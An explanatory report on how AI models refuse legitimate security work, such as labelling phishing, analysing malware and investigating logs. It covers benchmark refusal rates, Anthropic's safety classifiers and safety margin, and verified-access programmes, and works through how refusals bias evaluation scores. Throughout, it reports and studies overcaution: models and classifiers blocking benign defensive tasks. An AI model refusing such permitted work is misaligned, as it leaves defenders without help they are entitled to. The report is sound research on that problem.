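*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on both defence and attack. For defence, it used BOTS v1, a public exercise in which the model searches a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. For attack, it used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges in an isolated environment, where the model must break a system or a cipher to find a hidden piece of text. The study ran every question and challenge three times.

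| Model | Log investigation: runs with a refusal | Hacking: runs that failed with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) | 117 of 117 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 93 | 106 of 117 (90.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 93 | 39 of 117 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 93 | 10 of 117 (8.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 93 (2.2%) | 5 of 117 (4.3%) |

How often Fable 5 and Sol refuse depends almost entirely on the task. The two columns use different counting rules. In the log investigation, Kassianik and colleagues counted any refusal during a run, even if the model went on to answer correctly. In the hacking challenges, they counted only refusals in failed runs. These rules can't explain the gap between the tasks, because the broader rule applies to the task with fewer refusals.

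The refusal rate on the investigation is consistent with the student competition, where models refused no log analysis tasks. This rate may understate refusals on unfamiliar logs, because BOTS v1 dates from 2017 and its answers are public. Sol may have recognised the exercise, since it earned half the available points without access to the logs.

Refusals can depend on the user's account as well as the task. After OpenAI verified their account, the researchers ran Sol again, and its success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Refused runs count as failures, so at most 12.8% of the new runs were refused. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other changes between the two dates may have contributed. Reports of a commercial model's refusal rate should still state the account's access level, because two customers may get very different results from a model with the same name.

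There is much less evidence on malware code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) examines how models untangle obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused all three times when the code included readable malware. When the malware was obfuscated, the model decoded it in full, which suggests that a model is more likely to refuse when it is immediately clear what the code does. With three attempts per model, the refusal rates are very uncertain. A model that refused half of such requests would still refuse three in a row one time in eight.

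Models can also refuse often in tests that aren't about attack or defence. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate an environment in text, four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of the items, nearly always because a safeguard had flagged cybersecurity content.

### Reports from live incidents

Tests may miss problems that arise when a security team pastes material from a real attack into a prompt. The clearest account is *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It describes a break-in that July by an autonomous AI agent, which carried out thousands of actions on the company's servers over a weekend. The security team wanted a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack.

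The team first tried leading commercial models, but the work involved submitting large amounts of attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's account is an anecdote, so it can't show how often models refuse security work. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers or say how many requests they blocked, and a team whose requests went through would have had little reason to write about it.

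*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a commentary for the security company Cisco Talos, discusses refusals during incident response, but it uses the same break-in as its example, so it doesn't add a second case. Bianco writes that switching models delayed the response, whereas Hugging Face mentions no delay in its own account. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse.

Differences in the input may explain why Hugging Face's experience seems to conflict with the low refusal rates on log investigation. In BOTS v1, the model runs searches and reads the results to answer one question at a time, whereas Hugging Face sent in bulk the commands and code that an attacker had just used. A model could therefore refuse almost nothing on a benchmark that contains only short log excerpts and still be unusable on the full record of an attack.

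## Why models refuse to analyse malicious material

A model's training can lead it to treat the analysis of an attack as an attack, and a separate safety classifier can make the same error for different reasons.

### Refusals learned in training

A developer usually starts with a written policy on what the model should refuse. According to Linder and colleagues, the developer then uses both people and software to derive examples from the policy, and trains the model on them to refuse or flag malicious requests. The examples can't cover every case, so the model has to generalise to requests it hasn't seen.

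Refusing harmful requests works well when they look different from harmless ones, but a malicious email quoted for analysis looks exactly like one written to cause harm. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A scammer who writes "Your account is suspended, confirm your password here" uses the sentence to deceive someone. An analyst who pastes the same sentence under the question "Is this phishing?" only mentions it, and only the question shows the difference. If the email has 300 words and the question has three, the scammer wrote about 99% of the prompt.

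If phishing text appeared in a model's training mainly inside requests it should refuse, the model could learn to treat the text itself as a reason to refuse. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because outsiders can't inspect the training examples. It fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that refused prompts tend to have similar meanings.

Mishra and colleagues saw a similar confusion in labelling, when their models flagged harmless requests that discussed phishing. But their instructions told the models to answer "phishing" whenever the intent was uncertain, so the models may have raised some of these false alarms only because they were following instructions.

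Models that are similarly good at recognising malicious requests can differ widely in whether they refuse them. Two of the study's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 14B, were almost equally good at spotting requests for phishing material, but behaved very differently when they received such requests as instructions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing requests it failed to recognise | 0.9% | 0.8% |
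| Benign requests it wrongly flagged | 26.0% | 20.7% |
| Requests for phishing web pages it answered | 5% | 99.5% |
| Requests for phishing emails it answered | 4% | 98.5% |

This comparison is better evidence than the study's headline figure, a 98.5% success rate for voice scams. That figure comes from Vicuna 13B, which wasn't one of the five models that labelled the requests. The majority vote of those five determined most of the correct labels, so their recognition rates are probably too high, but this can't explain the gap of more than 90 points in the last two rows.

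The study can't show how often these models would otherwise refuse to label phishing text, because the labelling instructions forbade refusals. The instructions also forbade acting on the text, which made it explicit that the text was a quotation.

### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5

Safety classifiers make a decision separate from the model's. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a vetted group. According to The Hacker News (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. The two products therefore differ largely in their classifiers.

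Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers examine both what the user asks and what the model produces. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity task, it stops Fable 5 from responding. The user gets a notice, and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A block therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 would have declined.

In July, Anthropic set out the four categories of use that it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

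| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware; phishing that delivers malware | Block all requests |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests; exploit development; credential theft | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
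| Benign use | Malware reverse engineering; log analysis; incident response | Allow |

Anthropic regards any block on benign work, including malware reverse engineering and log analysis, as a likely false positive. It doesn't list labelling suspicious emails and files, but that task fits best with the benign work of a security team.

That doesn't make such blocks rare. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals, warned in October that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the company's general models. This warning is a better guide to what an analyst should expect than the July list, which describes what Anthropic wants the classifiers to allow.

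Phishing doesn't fit neatly into the four categories. Anthropic prohibits phishing that delivers malware, but these classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that have no malware or other cyber context. An email that asks for a bank password contains no malware, yet credential theft is in the high-risk category. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics, but doesn't say whether fraud is one of them. A test set that mixes infected attachments, fake login pages and romance scams might therefore trigger several classifiers, or none.

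### The safety margin

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier Anthropic model's, and the company expected it to frustrate users. At the end of June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic improved the classifier. It now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

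The next version, Fable 5.1, also has a wide margin. Anthropic reports that it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates to a similar classifier for biology that made it trigger on far fewer benign requests. A measured refusal rate may therefore be wrong six months later, even for a model with the same name.

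An example with invented numbers shows what a provider gains and loses by widening the margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for suspicion and blocks those that reach a threshold. It receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are legitimate.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
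| 90 | 30 | 99 (1%) | 59% |
| 50 | 10 | 495 (5%) | 85% |
| 20 | 2 | 1,980 (20%) | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests but adds 396 false blocks, or about 20 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops only eight more and adds another 1,485 false blocks, or about 186 for each. The second step makes sense only if one missed harmful request does more damage than 186 false blocks.

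Legitimate users receive most of the blocks at every threshold, because harmful requests are rare. A high share of mistaken blocks therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is bad. A better classifier could reduce both mistaken blocks and missed harmful requests, whereas changing the threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

### How often Fable 5's safeguards triggered

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users and topics, so it is little guide to how often the safeguards triggered in security work. If one session in fifty concerned security, the safeguards could have triggered in every one of those sessions and the average could still have been below 5%.

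Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. All three are on Anthropic's benign list or close to it. A Ukrainian article on the complaints, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that Fable refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, suspected that the classifier reacted to keywords, since a request for secure code could trigger it.

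These are anecdotes from the days after the launch, so they don't give a refusal rate. The keyword theory also fits poorly with the log investigation by Kassianik and colleagues, in which Fable 5 rarely refused questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. A filter that reacted to any security vocabulary should have blocked far more of those questions. But Anthropic may have changed the classifier between the complaints and the investigation.

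### Whether false blocks are an acceptable price

Providers justify refusals partly on the grounds that the same request can serve attack or defence. Linder and colleagues give the example of scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a routine check or the start of a break-in. The model can't check who is asking or whether they have permission, and anyone can claim good intentions.

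The threat is also real. Anthropic analysed malicious use of its models and found that the most common activities were preparations for an attack, such as writing malware. Linder and colleagues add that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. If missing a single malicious request might contribute to one of those attacks, 186 false blocks could be justified.

Defenders reply that blocking a request does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests lend this some support. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

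Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, quoted in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, calls the safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thinks slowing attackers down is valuable, but doubts that the safeguards will stop those with the most time and money. Those attackers are also the most likely to carry out the rare, very harmful attacks that the providers worry about.

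Defenders also have alternatives, such as the open model that Hugging Face used. But a security team responding to an attack has less time to find a substitute than an attacker who is still planning.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the wide margin on different grounds. Anthropic was never going to release the model without strong safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was to use Opus all the time. This is a good argument for a customer who does many kinds of work. It offers less to a malware analyst who is sent back to Opus on every task, although that analyst is no worse off than before. It also assumes that the fallback is on, which isn't the default in Anthropic's API.

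Most of this dispute is about finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, where one good answer could do serious damage. Providers have a much weaker case for blocking labelling requests. A scammer could submit drafts to find out which ones look suspicious, but could do the same with an ordinary spam filter. Blocking these requests therefore adds very little safety, so false blocks are hard to justify except as a side effect of a classifier that can't tell labelling from more dangerous work.

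### Judging a request by its technical content

Linder and colleagues propose that providers base refusals on what a request would accomplish, and disregard the purpose the user gives. They worked with security practitioners to develop five ratings:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer would help a defender
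- how often legitimate users make such requests

A provider can combine the ratings into a policy. The strictest example in the paper uses only two ratings and allows a request if its potential for harm is low and its benefit to defenders is at least moderate.

Requests that look alike can receive different ratings. The paper includes two requests for instructions on making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same class. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less technically demanding and more common among legitimate users, so a provider could allow it and refuse the Cisco request.

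The question "Is this email phishing?" should do well under this scheme, because answering it carries out no part of an attack and defenders ask it constantly. One label has little benefit, but a system that labels a company's incoming mail would probably be useful enough to meet even the strict policy's standard.

The scheme works for labelling only if the ratings apply to the task and not to the pasted text. A classifier that rated the email's request to enter a password on a fake page would repeat the confusion between use and mention. Linder and colleagues leave automatic rating to future work, and even their experts sometimes could not agree, for instance on whether extracting data from a particular Windows file required an apprentice's skill or a practitioner's. The framework also rates each prompt separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over a series of requests.

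The experts may have gone too far in ignoring what users say about themselves. They disregarded stated intent even when it was openly malicious, whereas Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from users it has vetted. Anthropic's rule makes more sense because, although attackers have a reason to claim good intentions, honest users have no reason to claim bad ones.

### Verified access

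The other remedy is to check who the user is. OpenAI launched a pilot in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and added more levels of access in April. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate work. The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak security products and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

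Malware analysis is in the lowest tier of both programmes. The table compares those tiers under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI had in force around the start of December 2026.

| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over |
| Models with relaxed safeguards | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
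| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Approval doesn't include zero retention |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. These rules limit the damage from a stolen key, which would also give the thief the relaxed safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though Red Team decisions are currently taking longer.

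An independent malware researcher can use Blue, OpenAI's lower access tier, to get fewer refusals from the company's older models but not from its latest ones. In June, OpenAI recommended the Trusted Access version of GPT-5.5, then the programme's default model, for most defensive work, including malware analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only organisations can apply for Red.

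Some evidence suggests that verifying an account reduces refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more hacking challenges after OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account, although other changes may have contributed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to remove every refusal. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered vetted defenders fewer classifier-based refusals but still blocked activities such as credential theft. Anthropic warns approved users that both the model and the classifiers may block permitted work.

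Verification may reduce refusals less for phishing than for malware. Anthropic's Defense Access programme adjusts only the company's cybersecurity safeguards, which don't cover fraud without malware. If a separate fraud classifier blocks a fake bank message, the programme probably won't help.

These programmes also give the companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's reasons for rejecting applicants include the legal environment they operate in and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement. Two equally legitimate research groups could therefore run the same benchmark under different safeguards if only one qualified.

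Approval alone doesn't always change the safeguards. On Anthropic's API, an administrator has to assign the programme to a workspace other than the default one. OpenAI's Daybreak is off until an administrator enables it, and for some models each request must also specify it. An approved researcher who skips these steps will still be measuring the refusals that ordinary customers get.

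## Why refused items are not a random sample

A refusal rate gives the share of items missing from an evaluation, but the effect on the score depends on which items they are. If a model refused one message in ten at random, the messages it answered would resemble the full set, and its score on them would be a fair estimate. Real refusals are more selective. The models in the student competition refused about a third of malware analysis requests and no log analysis requests, so a score based only on their answers would underrepresent malware analysis.

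### The three kinds of missing data

Statisticians developed the theory of missing data for problems such as surveys in which some people skip a question. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The usual classification of missing data into three kinds grew out of that work.

In a labelling benchmark, the evaluator has every message and its true label. When the model refuses, the missing value is the label it would have given. Y is the true label, X is anything else the evaluator has recorded about the message, such as its topic or length, and P is the missing prediction.

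| Kind | Probability of refusal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for every message | The provider suspends the account partway through a shuffled test set |
| Missing at random | Depends on X and Y, but not on P once X and Y are known | The model refuses a quarter of phishing messages, whether or not it would have recognised them |
| Missing not at random | Depends on P even when X and Y are known | The model refuses the phishing messages that it would have labelled wrongly |

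The term "missing at random" is confusing because the refusals in that example fall only on phishing. It means that, among messages with the same recorded features, refusals are unrelated to the missing predictions.

"Missing at random" also has more than one definition. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's original condition covers only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. A run with no refusals automatically meets it, even if the model would refuse many messages in another run. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, which is more useful to an evaluator who wants to describe a model and not just one run. Rubin's paper doesn't use the phrase "missing completely at random", but it has a related condition, "observed at random".

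Refusal is label-dependent when its probability differs between malicious and benign items. If refusal depends only on the label, the predictions in a benchmark are missing at random, because the evaluator knows every true label. A company that uses the model's answers to estimate how much phishing it receives has a harder problem. It doesn't know the true labels, and the items the model refuses are disproportionately phishing, so its data are missing not at random. *Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* gives a similar example from health research, in which smoking status is missing not at random if it affects whose data are missing even among people of the same social class.

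When refusal depends on a message's content, it is harder to say which kind of missing data results. The evaluator has the full text, so in principle the predictions are missing at random. But because no two messages are quite alike, the evaluator can in practice compare only broad groups, such as romance scams or fake invoices. If something that varies within a group affects both refusal and accuracy, the predictions are in effect missing not at random.

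Difficulty usually has the same effect, because the model is likely to get difficult messages wrong. The exception is when the evaluator has a good separate measure of difficulty, such as other models' results on the same messages.

### Effects on an answered-only score

Model B, from the earlier example, caught 180 of the 200 phishing messages and wrongly flagged 24 of the 800 benign ones. The table shows what its answered-only scores would have been if it had refused some of the messages.

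| Messages refused | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Half of all messages, at random | 95.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| 100 phishing messages, at random | 96.2% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| 100 phishing messages, including all 20 it would have missed | 97.3% | 80.6% | 100% | 89.3% |
| 100 phishing messages, all of which it would have caught | 95.1% | 76.9% | 80.0% | 78.4% |

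When refusals fall at random across all messages, the scores stay the same on average and the only drawback is a smaller sample. More generally, according to *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, an analysis of the complete cases is always valid when data are missing completely at random.

When Model B refuses a random subset of the phishing messages and no benign ones, the effect is the same as lowering the base rate of phishing. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, but precision drops by nine points because phishing makes up 11% of the answered messages instead of 20%. Accuracy rises slightly because Model B makes fewer errors on benign messages, which are now a larger share of the total.

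*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* describes the same pattern in regression. Dropping incomplete cases doesn't bias the estimated effect of a variable if the chance that data are missing depends only on that variable, but it generally does if that chance also depends on the outcome. Here the true label is the variable and the model's prediction is the outcome.

If refusal depends only on the label, an evaluator can correct for it by counting each answered phishing message twice, since Model B answered half of them. This restores the original counts of 180 caught and 20 missed, and therefore the original precision and F1.

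No such correction works for the last two rows. Model B refuses 100 phishing messages in both, as in the row above, but its recall is 100% in one and 80% in the other. The evaluator, who sees only the refusals and the remaining answers, can't tell whether the true recall is higher or lower than the measured recall. Doubling the answered phishing messages would not change the error in recall.

### Refusals that depend on the true label

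To measure label-dependent refusal, an evaluator needs both malicious and benign items and a model that refuses a fair number of them. The security studies mostly lack one of these. Lu, Medeiros and colleagues tested only scams, and Campbell and colleagues tested only legitimate requests. In Ji and Kim's test, Llama refused only phishing sites, but the test included few benign sites.

Biology provides better data. *BioFirewall* asked models to screen protein sequences that included both benign controls and safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins. It first tested 200 sequences, then the full set of 844 from which they were drawn.

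| Model | Sequences | Toxin stand-ins refused | Benign sequences refused | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 844 | 368 of 482 | 24 of 362 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 844 | 399 of 482 | 136 of 362 | 2.2 |

Both models refused the toxin stand-ins more often in both runs. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the ratio for Opus is three times as large in the full set as in the panel.

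These refusals changed the mix of sequences used to calculate the answered-only scores. Toxin stand-ins made up 57% of the full set but only 25% of the sequences that Opus answered. Opus flagged 28% of the toxin stand-ins it answered. Counting each refusal as an alarm would have raised that figure to 83%.

The 28% may be a poor guide to Opus's ability. Opus might have refused the sequences that it most clearly recognised as toxins, in which case it answered the harder ones. It might also have refused for reasons unrelated to its ability to identify toxins. *BioFirewall* describes refusal as correlated with hazard but not as a finding that the sequence is hazardous.

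Refusal depends on the model as well as the item. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 844 requests and cleared all 482 toxin stand-ins. The three models' results show that a commercial model's refusals can remove far more of one class than the other. All three models come from Anthropic, so the results are weak evidence about other companies' models, and protein sequences are very different from emails.

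### Refusals that depend on content

Refused items can also differ from answered items with the same true label. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language while keeping its meaning. They had removed the neutral texts from their collections, so every text was toxic. An automatic scorer generally rated the refused texts as more toxic than the average for their collection, with exceptions for some models.

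Refusal rates also varied with the target of the text. Texts about nationality had a share of the refusals that was 1.63 times their share of the data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. These figures include replies in which a model did the rewriting but added moral commentary. A labelling benchmark would not count such replies as refusals.

Without neutral texts, the study can't show whether refusal depends on the true label. It suggests that refusals could remove a much larger share of some kinds of phishing than others from a benchmark. For example, a model might refuse to label a crude extortion email but label a dull fake invoice. If the crude emails are the easiest to recognise, the refusals remove answers that would have been correct, and answered-only recall is too low.

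### Refusals and difficulty

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested whether the items a model refuses are harder than those it answers. Claude Fable 5 answered only 108 of the benchmark's 181 tasks on checking and analysing biological data. They measured each task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the points that eight other models lost on it.

The average difficulty was 0.309 for refused tasks and 0.262 for answered ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.47). This is no evidence of a link between difficulty and refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusals were random. Huang and colleagues warn against concluding that they were, and their other results support the warning.

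The refusal rate was about 50% in the easiest and hardest fifths of the tasks, and between 28% and 42% in the middle three. The test checks whether harder tasks tend to be refused more often, so it could easily miss this pattern.

Refusals also clustered strongly by subject. Of the 32 families of related tasks, Fable refused every task in 12 and none in 16. It refused all ten data-checking tasks on proteins, which were fairly easy, and none of the four tasks that linked predicted gene activity to disease, which were hard. Some of the clustering may come from the procedure, which skipped certain tasks after earlier refusals.

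Fable's answered-only score on the analysis tasks was misleading despite the high p-value. Fable scored 83.8 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight models scored on every task, scored 81.7. But when Huang and colleagues used Opus's results wherever Fable had none, the combined score was 79.1, lower than Opus's own.

The combined score uses Opus's results for every task that Fable didn't answer, so its drop below Opus's own score must come from the tasks that Fable did answer. Opus did better on those tasks, at least with the benchmark's weighting. Fable came out ahead only because its average left out tasks that Opus's included.

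Other models' results can also help an evaluator judge how much the refusals matter. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. In one task, models had to choose which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Given the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, Opus 4.7 refused about 5%, and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

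Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the missing verdicts are not missing at random. They checked how much this affected the comparison by recalculating the scores on the 187 of 250 items that every model had answered under both wordings. Every model's estimate changed by less than 0.01.

For Haiku, which had answered everything, this is good evidence that the lost items were not unusual. It is much weaker evidence for Sonnet, because nobody knows how Sonnet would have answered the items it refused. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also give worst-case bounds for Sonnet, which are wide.

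Refusals also complicate prompt comparisons on phishing benchmarks, because rewording an instruction can change whether the model answers. If one of two prompts provokes more refusals, their answered-only scores cover different emails. Part of any difference between the scores may then come from the emails rather than the quality of the prompts.

### Differences that disappear with the refusals

Sometimes the pattern of refusals is the result that matters, and filtering out refused items removes it. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Two models refused nothing, but the third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused prompts about North Koreans much more often than prompts about Americans.

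| Question put to Llama 3.1 8B | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it would feel about the person in a social situation | 43 of 60 refused | 20 of 60 refused | 2.15 |
| What action to take, such as on a housing request | 58 of 60 refused | 33 of 60 refused | 1.76 |

Tests for bias often discard refusals and score only the remaining text, which can't show whether a model refused more often for one group than another. Even without the refusals, some scoring tools found more bias in the answers about North Koreans. The gap in refusals may have a cause other than prejudice, because mentions of North Korea could trigger rules about sanctions.

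Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven scoring tools on them, but none identified the gap. Several tools gave lower bias scores than before, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. One gave a higher score, but only because its list of hurtful words included "can", which matched the "can" in "I can't".

A flaw in the refusal detector could also have hidden most of the gap in the second set of prompts. Twenty of Llama's refusals there, all about North Koreans, used a curly apostrophe in "can't". A search for the phrase with a straight apostrophe missed them, which lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. Detection errors, like refusals, can therefore be concentrated in one group, which makes them more serious than a small error in the total count.

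Items in a phishing benchmark could be grouped by language, type of scam or imitated company. A model could refuse most romance scams and still have excellent recall on the items it answered because it labelled fake invoices well. Only a separate refusal rate for each type of scam would show the problem.

### What a refusal says about the message

If a model refuses phishing messages more often than benign ones, a refusal is evidence that the message is phishing. For example, a model that refuses 50 of 200 phishing messages and 10 of 800 benign ones has a refusal rate of 25% for phishing and 1.25% for benign messages.

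The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

0.25 / 0.0125 = 20

A phishing message is thus 20 times as likely as a benign one to provoke a refusal. This does not mean that a refused message is 20 times as likely to be phishing as benign, because that also depends on how common phishing is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

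odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

Before taking the refusal into account, the odds that a message in the test set is phishing are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 5/6, or 83%. This matches the counts, since 50 of the 60 refused messages are phishing.

If only 1% of mail is phishing, the odds that a message is phishing are 1 to 99 before the refusal is considered. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. In a stream of 10,000 messages, Model A would refuse 25 of the 100 phishing messages and about 124 of the 9,900 benign ones. Most of the refused messages would be harmless, even though Model A refuses as selectively as it did in the test set.

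The same calculation works for any likelihood ratio. The table includes the two ratios from *BioFirewall*'s full set to show how much the strength of the evidence can vary, although they come from protein sequences, not mail.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of phishing if 20% of mail is phishing | If 1% of mail is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B answers "phishing" | 30 | 88% | 23% |
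| Model A refuses | 20 | 83% | 17% |
| A model refuses as selectively as Opus 4.8 | 11.5 | 74% | 10% |
| A model refuses as selectively as Sonnet 5 | 2.2 | 35% | 2% |
| Model A gives either label | 0.76 | 16% | 0.8% |

Model A's refusals are almost as informative as Model B's phishing labels. Where phishing is rare, a refusal with Sonnet's likelihood ratio would be nearly useless, because it would raise the probability that an item is phishing only from 1% to about 2%.

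The last row shows that 16% of the messages Model A labels are phishing, compared with 20% of the full test set. This lower share reduces answered-only precision even if Model A labels each message no worse than it would have without the refusals.

The likelihood ratio of 20 is also imprecise, because it depends on only ten benign refusals. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 39. If 1% of messages are phishing, the probability that a refused message is phishing could be from about 9% to 28%.

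The likelihood ratio may also change with the type of benign mail. If the benign messages in the test set are mostly newsletters and receipts, Model A may rarely refuse them. A security company's benign mail would include phishing warnings and discussions of malware, which could provoke many more refusals. If Model A refused 5% of that mail and still refused 25% of phishing, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. Attackers have also tried to provoke refusals deliberately, so they can cause some of a model's missing answers.

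## Ways to score a refusal, worked through on one test set

Model A, from the last example, did well on the messages it didn't refuse. Among these, it caught 141 of the 150 phishing messages and wrongly flagged 16 of the 790 benign ones.

| | Model A answers "phishing" | Model A answers "benign" | Model A refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message is phishing | 141 | 9 | 50 | 200 |
| Message is benign | 16 | 774 | 10 | 800 |
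| Total | 157 | 783 | 60 | 1,000 |

Model A's F1 ranges from 77% to 92%, depending on how the evaluator scores its 60 refusals. Model B, which labelled all 1,000 messages, has an F1 of 89%, so the scoring rule also determines which model has the higher F1.

### Four scoring rules

An answered-only score excludes refusals, which leaves the 940 messages that Model A labelled. On these, recall is 141/150 (94.0%) and accuracy is 915/940 (97.3%).

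The other common rules give full-set scores, which cover all 1,000 messages. One rule counts refusals as wrong, so the 50 refused phishing messages become false negatives and the 10 refused benign ones become false positives. Recall drops to 141/200, or 70.5%. No real mail filter could behave this way, because it would have to deliver the refused phishing messages and block the refused benign ones, and a refusal doesn't show which is which.

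Fail-open and fail-closed scoring do match ways a filter could handle a refusal. A fail-open filter treats a refused message as benign and lets it through, so Model A misses the 50 phishing messages it refused but gets the 10 benign ones right. A fail-closed filter treats a refused message as phishing and stops it, so Model A gets credit for 191 phishing messages but also raises 10 more false alarms.

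| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, refusals excluded | 97.3% | 89.8% | 94.0% | 2.03% | 91.9% |
| Model A, refusals wrong | 91.5% | 84.4% | 70.5% | 3.25% | 76.8% |
| Model A, fail-open | 92.5% | 89.8% | 70.5% | 2.00% | 79.0% |
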